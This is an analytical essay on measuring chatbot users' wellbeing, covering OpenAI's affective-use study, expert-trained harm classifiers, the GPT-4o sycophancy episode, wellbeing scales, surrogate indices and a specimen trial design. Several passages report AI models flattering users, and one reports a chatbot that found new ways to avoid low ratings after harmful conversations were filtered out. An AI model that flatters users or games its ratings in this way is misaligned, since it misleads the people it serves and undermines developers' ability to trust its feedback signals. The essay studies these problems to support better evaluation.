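In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used automated tools to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. They also ran a randomised trial, paying particular attention to voice mode, in which close to 1,000 people used ChatGPT under different settings for 28 days.

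In the trial, the effect of voice on emotional wellbeing depended on factors such as how people felt at the start and how long they used ChatGPT in total. Researchers assigned the settings at random, but people largely chose how long to talk, so total use may not have caused the differences associated with it. If heavy users end the month lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have talked to it more. Comparing them with people who felt the same at the start helps, but a bereavement in the second week could still increase both loneliness and use.

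Phang and colleagues also found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. A company would therefore get different data by sampling conversations than by sampling users. Suppose ten of 1,000 users each have 50 emotional conversations a month, and the other 990 each have one every two months. The ten users produce 500 such conversations a month, and the others produce 495. About half of a random sample of emotional conversations would come from the ten heavy users, but a random sample of 100 users would include only one of them on average.

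A trial with 1,000 ordinary participants would therefore contain about ten such people, spread over several settings. The trial might find no average effect even if ChatGPT seriously harmed most of them. PwC's survey was about ten times as large and reached several hundred problem gamblers.

The gambling label most similar to hours of chatbot use is the amount of betting. A gambling operator could compare that amount with its customers' scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) to choose a threshold. The same number of hours with a chatbot might reflect a month of loneliness or a large coding project, so a chatbot company would at least have to separate emotional use from other use before setting a threshold.

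### Expert judgement

Experts can notice harm that users miss, as OpenAI's testers partly did in April 2025. Their judgement is expensive, so researchers often train a model to imitate it. Luettgau and colleagues recruited licensed clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to rate possible chatbot answers from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful), then trained a small language model on the ratings. The model's rating exactly matched the experts' 70% of the time.

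A second version, which only had to separate safe answers (levels 0 and 1) from harmful ones (levels 3 and 4), was right 96% of the time. This test left out the borderline answers at level 2, so a developer who quotes only the 96% will overestimate how well the tool works on real conversations. The PGSI models also had trouble with moderate cases.

The researchers used this tool to screen the chatbot's messages in the trial, then read the ones it had flagged. They concluded that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful and that, without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. Reading the flagged messages removes false alarms but can't reveal harmful messages that the tool missed, so the true rate could be higher.

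A high rate of agreement between raters can also be mostly due to chance. For the set of statements about harmful behaviour, Cheng and colleagues had two trained students judge whether 388 sentences described something that a chatbot could do harm by endorsing. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences. But one said yes to 85% of them and the other to 97%, so random answers at those rates would agree about 83% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.12. Since both students found most of the sentences harmful, the set is still good enough for calculating an average, but it would be a poor source of labels for training a model to tell harmful statements from harmless ones.

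Agreement was higher than that even between the Swedish interviews and questionnaires about gambling disorder, although those were used to assess a person's condition. Judging a chatbot's answer is easier in one way, because the whole answer is on the page, but its effect depends on a reader the rater has never met. Advice to leave a partner, for example, may get that reader out of a dangerous relationship or do serious harm.

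Experts may also like what users like. In *When AI Gives Advice*, two studies with 210 participants in total, experts compared advice from language models with the top-voted advice on Reddit. They ranked the models higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The experts apparently noticed GPT-4o's flattery and still thought the rest of its advice was better. They may have been right, since an answer can be both flattering and useful, but their overall ranking alone would have rewarded the more sycophantic model.

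### What companies train on and what they monitor

A signal can do harm even if no company trains on it directly. If a company launches only models that score well on usage, it selects for usage, much as best-of-n sampling selects for high reward. OpenAI's account of the April update makes it possible to separate the signals' role in training from their role in launch decisions.

| Signal | Reward in training? | Role in the launch decision |
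|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | Yes | Counted in favour of launch |
| Side-by-side preferences of test users | OpenAI doesn't say | Part of the user test |
| Usage patterns | OpenAI doesn't say | Part of the user test |
| Expert testers' impressions | OpenAI doesn't say | Overruled, but OpenAI says such warnings can now block a launch |
| Tests for sycophancy | OpenAI doesn't say | None at the time, but OpenAI began adding them afterwards |

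Choosing which model to launch is a much weaker form of selection than training. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it was choosing among a handful of models, while a training run compares a very large number of answers. But the launch decision comes after training, when the company has no later test to correct a mistake.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and better user tests. These changes mostly affect monitoring. The promise most relevant to training was to revise how OpenAI collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say it would stop using thumbs ratings.

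Sharma and colleagues report that human feedback still plays a central part in training, but that developers now often add artificial examples based on a written description of how the model should behave. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next, but acknowledges that its safeguards, which mostly check one exchange at a time, may miss patterns that build up over many conversations.

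Few chatbot companies seem to have the data to do better. Anderson and colleagues point out that they rarely observe whether a conversation changed what a person did or helped with the problem that brought them there. Ratings of long-term satisfaction would be easier to collect, and they should catch cases like the users who regretted sending messages Claude had written. They would be less likely to catch the cases of people who came to believe in a conspiracy against them, because most of those people showed no regret and might well still report being satisfied six months later.

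## Building a better wellbeing signal

A developer that wants a better signal than thumbs ratings first has to decide what wellbeing means for its product. Suppose Ruth, who gambles online, tells a chatbot that she owes £9,000 on a loan her husband doesn't know about. Telling her that many people end up in debt may bring relief tonight. Helping her block the gambling site may prevent further harm. Persuading her to tell her husband about the loan may ruin her week, but six months later she may think it was the best advice she got all year.

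| Outcome | How to measure it | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Relief now | Mood before and after the conversation | Comfort that puts off a hard decision |
| Absence of harm | Questions about depression, gambling or debt, weeks later | People who are no worse off but no better off either |
| A life going well by the person's own later judgement | Life satisfaction, or regret about a decision, months later | False beliefs that the person still holds |

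All three are reasonable goals, and a crisis line might rightly choose the first. But if a single score combines them, a chatbot can offset harm with comfort. A team can check whether it has settled on an outcome by having several members rank the three answers to Ruth. If their rankings differ, they are still aiming at different outcomes, and a questionnaire can't resolve that disagreement.

### What the scales can detect

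The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people to judge their life as a whole. *Modeling Bivariate Change in Individual Differences* lists its five statements, including "I am satisfied with my life", each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Totals run from 5 to 35, and *Psychiatric health of Icelandic adults 40 years or older* gives 26 to 30 as the range for "satisfied".

The PERMA-Profiler has three questions each on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight more questions cover topics such as health and loneliness. Researchers calculate the total in different ways. *PERMA-Profiler as a multidimensional measure of well-being in a French context* uses only the 15 core questions, while *The Importance of Well-Being on Resiliency of Filipino Adults* averages everything except negative emotions. A developer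 should choose the formula before seeing any answers.

In the French study, 612 adults answered the questionnaire, and about 175 answered it again 30 to 38 days later. The researchers could distinguish a change in one person's total from measurement error only if it was at least 1.37 points, which is also the standard deviation of the scores. A half-point improvement would be a remarkable result for a chatbot, but nobody could distinguish it from error in Ruth's answers alone. The threshold counts real ups and downs during the month as error, so the questionnaire's actual measurement error may be smaller. Still, a developer who wants to trace a change to a chatbot has to treat those ups and downs as noise too.

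The Satisfaction with Life Scale is no more precise. The Icelandic paper cites a retest correlation of 0.88 among students, and *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* found a standard deviation of 5.2 among 4,999 people. These figures imply that one person's score must change by about 5 points to be distinguishable from measurement error, though they come from different populations.

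Averages are far more precise than individual scores. With 3,000 people, the standard error of the average PERMA score is only about 0.025 points. The scales therefore suit comparisons between large groups but are a poor way to reward single conversations.

They also can't replace measures of harm. In the six-year study, changes in life satisfaction correlated at only −0.30 with changes in anxiety, so a developer who wants to avoid making people anxious has to ask about anxiety directly.

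### A mode that users switch on

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a position paper by Anderson and colleagues, calls on providers to offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in to this mode and choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagrees, it would give a short reason tied to the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

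The provider would ask willing users how things turned out days or weeks later. It would use their reports for evaluation first, and train on them only once someone had validated them. For training, it could choose among the three signals described earlier, which range from scores for single answers, the easiest to collect, to comparisons of whole series of conversations, the hardest.

One objection is that ordinary preference training already gives people what they want, and that a chatbot that pushes back will seem intrusive. Anderson and colleagues reply that the usual mode would stay the default. This meets the objection, but the new mode may then reach very few people. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use the controls over what they see. They cite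 an internal Meta document on hiding "like" counts. When people had to switch the feature on, 0.72% did so, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. People who choose a coach are probably already wary of flattery, just as gamblers who set limits are already worried about their gambling, so Allan Brooks would have had little reason to switch it on.

Critics may also say that follow-ups are noisy, biased and a threat to privacy. The paper acknowledges the difficulty but argues that companies already optimise for engagement, which affects people's lives without anyone auditing the effect. That is a fair argument against doing nothing, but making follow-ups voluntary to protect privacy increases selection bias, and the paper doesn't explain how to correct for it. The paper also proposes that the chatbot watch for distress, lost sleep and growing dependence, which could require more monitoring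 than an occasional survey.

The paper addresses paternalism by letting users pick the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and turn it off, although Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels still steer people. This works well for someone who wants help with procrastination, but less well for someone with a delusion, who will overrule the chatbot when its disagreement matters most.

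The last objection is that better product design would be enough without changing the training. Anderson and colleagues predict that a model trained for approval would keep working against the design around it. Experiments by Williams and colleagues partly support this, since their chatbot found new ways to avoid low ratings after the researchers filtered out harmful conversations. Anderson and colleagues don't test their prediction directly, but a company could easily do so by randomly assigning users to either an existing model with coaching instructions or a retrained one, then following both groups. If users do as well with the instructions, retraining isn't worth the risk.

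### Predicting later outcomes from early ones

Waiting months for every result would make development very slow. Economists and medical researchers often use early measures, called surrogates, in place of a later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction of the later outcome.

Let S be the early measures, X what the developer knew about each person beforehand, and Y the later outcome. From past users whose later outcomes are on record, the developer estimates the surrogate index:

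μ(s, x) = the average of Y among people with S = s and X = x

In a new trial, the predicted effect on Y is the average μ among people who got the new version minus the average μ among people who got the old one. In the simplest case, μ is linear, and the developer multiplies the new version's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight and adds up the results.

Suppose past users' wellbeing scores after 12 weeks were 0.1 points higher for each extra point of relief they felt after a conversation, and 0.5 points higher if they had talked to the person concerned within a week. A new version raises relief by 0.4 points but lowers the share of users who have that talk by ten percentage points. The predicted effect on wellbeing is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.01 points, whereas an index that used only relief would predict a gain.

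*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for this to work. The first is that the two groups were alike to begin with, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that the early measures capture the whole effect, so once we know S and X, knowing which version a person used doesn't improve our prediction of Y. The third, comparability, is that the early measures predict Y equally well among past users and trial participants.

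Surrogacy can fail if the new version has an effect that no early measure records, such as making people slowly give up on their friends. It can also fail if a hidden cause affects both S and Y. If people with supportive families feel more relief and also do better later, the past data will exaggerate the effect of relief. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this can happen even when the whole effect passes through the early measures, and that short-term engagement can then rise while long-term retention falls.

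The early measure can also stop predicting later outcomes when what causes it changes. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on adverts, which predict purchases while the adverts are informative but not once they are clickbait. Similarly, relief may predict a good outcome while it comes from useful advice but not once it comes from flattery. Researchers can't detect any of these failures until they have later outcomes from the trial itself.

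Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had tracked employment for nine years. They set the long-term results aside and built an index from data on 13,725 people in three other places. With six quarters of early data, the index predicted that training had raised employment by 6.1 percentage points, compared with a true figure of 6.4. Assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points.

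This is a good result, but wellbeing is harder to predict. The index used early employment to predict average employment over 36 quarters, and that average included the first six quarters. The index also came close even though the researchers' test rejected comparability, one of its conditions, at six quarters. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

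Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tried the method on nine long trials in development economics. Its standard errors were about half as large as the trials' own, but it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. They couldn't tell how large this bias would be from how well the index predicted outcomes in past data. They suggest treating the estimate as a lower bound on the true benefit. That would be risky for a chatbot, because missing measures may shrink every estimate towards zero, making harms look smaller too.

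A company with many past trials can avoid most of the trouble with hidden causes by learning the weights from those trials instead of from past users. Chance differences between groups can still mislead it. If one group happens to contain happier people, its early and later scores will both be higher even if the new version did nothing. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) recommends splitting each trial's users at random and measuring the early effect in one half and the later effect in the other.

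### What recommender systems learned from surveys

Companies that rank posts and videos have years of experience with signals other than clicks. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a "like" is better evidence than a click that someone values an item, and that people may reply to a post because it angers them. Many companies therefore also survey their users. Cunningham and colleagues, summarising a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, report that five of the seven used surveys about single items, such as whether a post was worth the user's time.

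These surveys go to a random sample of users and items, whereas people choose whether to press a "see less" button. Because few items get an answer, the companies train models to predict what people would have said. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at 0.2, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. The wording of a survey also affects the answers. Many people rate almost anything four or five out of five, so YouTube tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

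Ranking by a better signal can reduce engagement at first. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months. Sigerson and colleagues, reporting on a later workshop with 15 platforms, consider such reversals rare overall but more common when a change affects content quality. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), Netflix staff tested surrogates on 200 experiments. Launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

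"Long-term" in this work nearly always means that users keep coming back. A lonely person can come back every day and be worse off for it, so an early measure that predicts retention well may still be a poor guide to wellbeing.

When platforms measured wellbeing, they found that changes to ranking had almost no effect, typically moving broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a major change to its feed and found no difference in general wellbeing. An Instagram study found that hiding "likes" reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such results don't prove the platforms harmless, since a small average effect can come from a large effect on a few people. The participants advised platforms to aim for something narrow, such as reducing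 unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, which is much easier than making teenagers happier.

### Rewards, constraints and alarms

Several measures usually work better than one if their errors have different causes. Adding two short survey questions to Australian bettors' account data, for example, clearly improved the University of Sydney model. Five questionnaires filled in by the same person add less than they seem to, because they can share the same error, and latent-class estimation won't expose an error that all five share. A developer would do better to combine one self-report, one record of what the person did and one judgement by somebody else.

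Long lists of measures also have drawbacks. Sigerson and colleagues found that decision-makers distrust an index if nobody can explain why it changed, and that an early measurement of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on. An early measurement is not always enough, though. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers optimised a policy directly on revenue from the first one to six months, and it did not detectably outperform the existing policy.

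A measure can serve as a reward, a constraint or an alarm. If a developer subtracts a flattery score from the reward, the chatbot can still flatter more as long as its ratings rise enough to offset the penalty. If the developer uses the score as a constraint instead, they reject any version that scores higher for flattery than the last one, however high its ratings. But training can still push flattery up to the limit, or towards kinds of flattery that the test doesn't detect.

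An alarm plays no part in training, and a person investigates when it goes off. It stops being independent if developers keep adjusting the model until the alarm no longer goes off. If each harmful version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the company submits ten, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

At least one measure of wellbeing should be kept out of training and hidden from the developers. An outside auditor can keep the questions secret, report only whether each version of the model passed, and limit how many versions the company may submit in a year. The company learns less from each failure this way, but a pass is stronger evidence that the model supports users' wellbeing.

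The developer should also save versions of the model during training so that it can go back to an earlier one if a later one is over-optimised.

### A specification for one chatbot

Suppose a company wants to train a coach mode that helps users with personal problems. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real company would have to adjust them to its users.

| Step | Choice | Sign that it has failed |
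|---|---|---|
| Name the outcome | The user's own judgement, after 12 weeks, of how they dealt with the problem | Staff disagree about which sample answers should score well |
| Choose other measures | PERMA total, plus questions on depression and anxiety | People score well but clinicians find them in trouble |
| Draw a panel | 10,000 users, chosen at random and followed even if they stop using the chatbot | People who didn't answer turn out to be doing worse |
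| Pick an early measure | Whether the user has done something about the problem after one week | It improves but the 12-week outcome doesn't |
| Train within limits | Five saved versions, each further from the original model | The reward rises while the one-week answers stay flat |
| Audit | Interviews that play no part in training | Interviewers find harm that the other measures missed |

The company trains on its usual helpfulness reward plus a prediction of the one-week answer. It then gives each of the five saved versions to 1,000 users from outside the panel and asks them the one-week question. The margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 0.09 standard deviations, which is too wide to detect a small decline, so the stopping rule favours less training. The company starts with the least trained version and moves to a more trained one only if that version's users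 give answers that are better by more than the margin. This rule will sometimes reject a real improvement, but a small improvement in a proxy isn't worth much risk.

The chosen version then goes to a random half of the panel, while the other half keeps the old model. Everyone fills in the PERMA questions at the start and again after 12 weeks, which gives people time to act on a decision and see some of its results. The number of people needed in each group is:

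n = 15.7 × (1 − ρ²) / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between a person's first and second scores. The constant 15.7 is set for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size at the usual 5% threshold. For an effect of 0.05 and no starting score, n is about 6,280. The French study found a correlation of 0.86 after a month. If the correlation is 0.8 after 12 weeks, n falls to about 2,260, so asking everyone the questions at the start reduces the required sample by nearly two-thirds.

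Detecting harm to a minority takes slightly more people. About 7% of participants in Luettgau and colleagues' trial became clearly more depressed or anxious, and detecting a rise to 9% takes about 2,900 people per group. If 60% of the panel answers after 12 weeks, each group will have 3,000 people, enough for both purposes. The company should phone a random 400 of the 4,000 who didn't answer and offer to pay them.

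The company launches the new version only if all of these hold:

- The 95% interval for the difference in users' later judgements lies entirely above zero.
- The interval for PERMA scores excludes a fall of 0.05 standard deviations or more.
- The interval for the share who became clearly more depressed or anxious excludes a rise of two percentage points or more.
- The new version passes the outside audit.

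A version with no effect on PERMA scores would meet the second condition about 90% of the time, and one that does no harm would meet the third about 86% of the time. An independent clinician reads reports of serious harm as they arrive and can end the trial at any point.

For the audit, clinicians interview 300 people from each group without knowing which version each person used. They ask about sleep, relationships and beliefs, including false beliefs that a satisfied user wouldn't report as a problem. With 300 people per group, the audit can detect a doubling of serious problems from 7% to 14%, but not a much smaller increase.

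The process takes about four months. If the company updates its models as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the results may arrive after it has replaced the model it tested. The results would still show whether the one-week answers had predicted the 12-week ones. Sigerson and colleagues report that even a few long trials are valuable for checking an early measure, but the check holds only for similar changes. Companies also tend to end obviously bad trials early, so early measures are tested mostly on changes that went well. A one-week question that worked for a change in tone may fail when the company gives the chatbot a longer memory, so the first trial of that kind should run the full 12 weeks.
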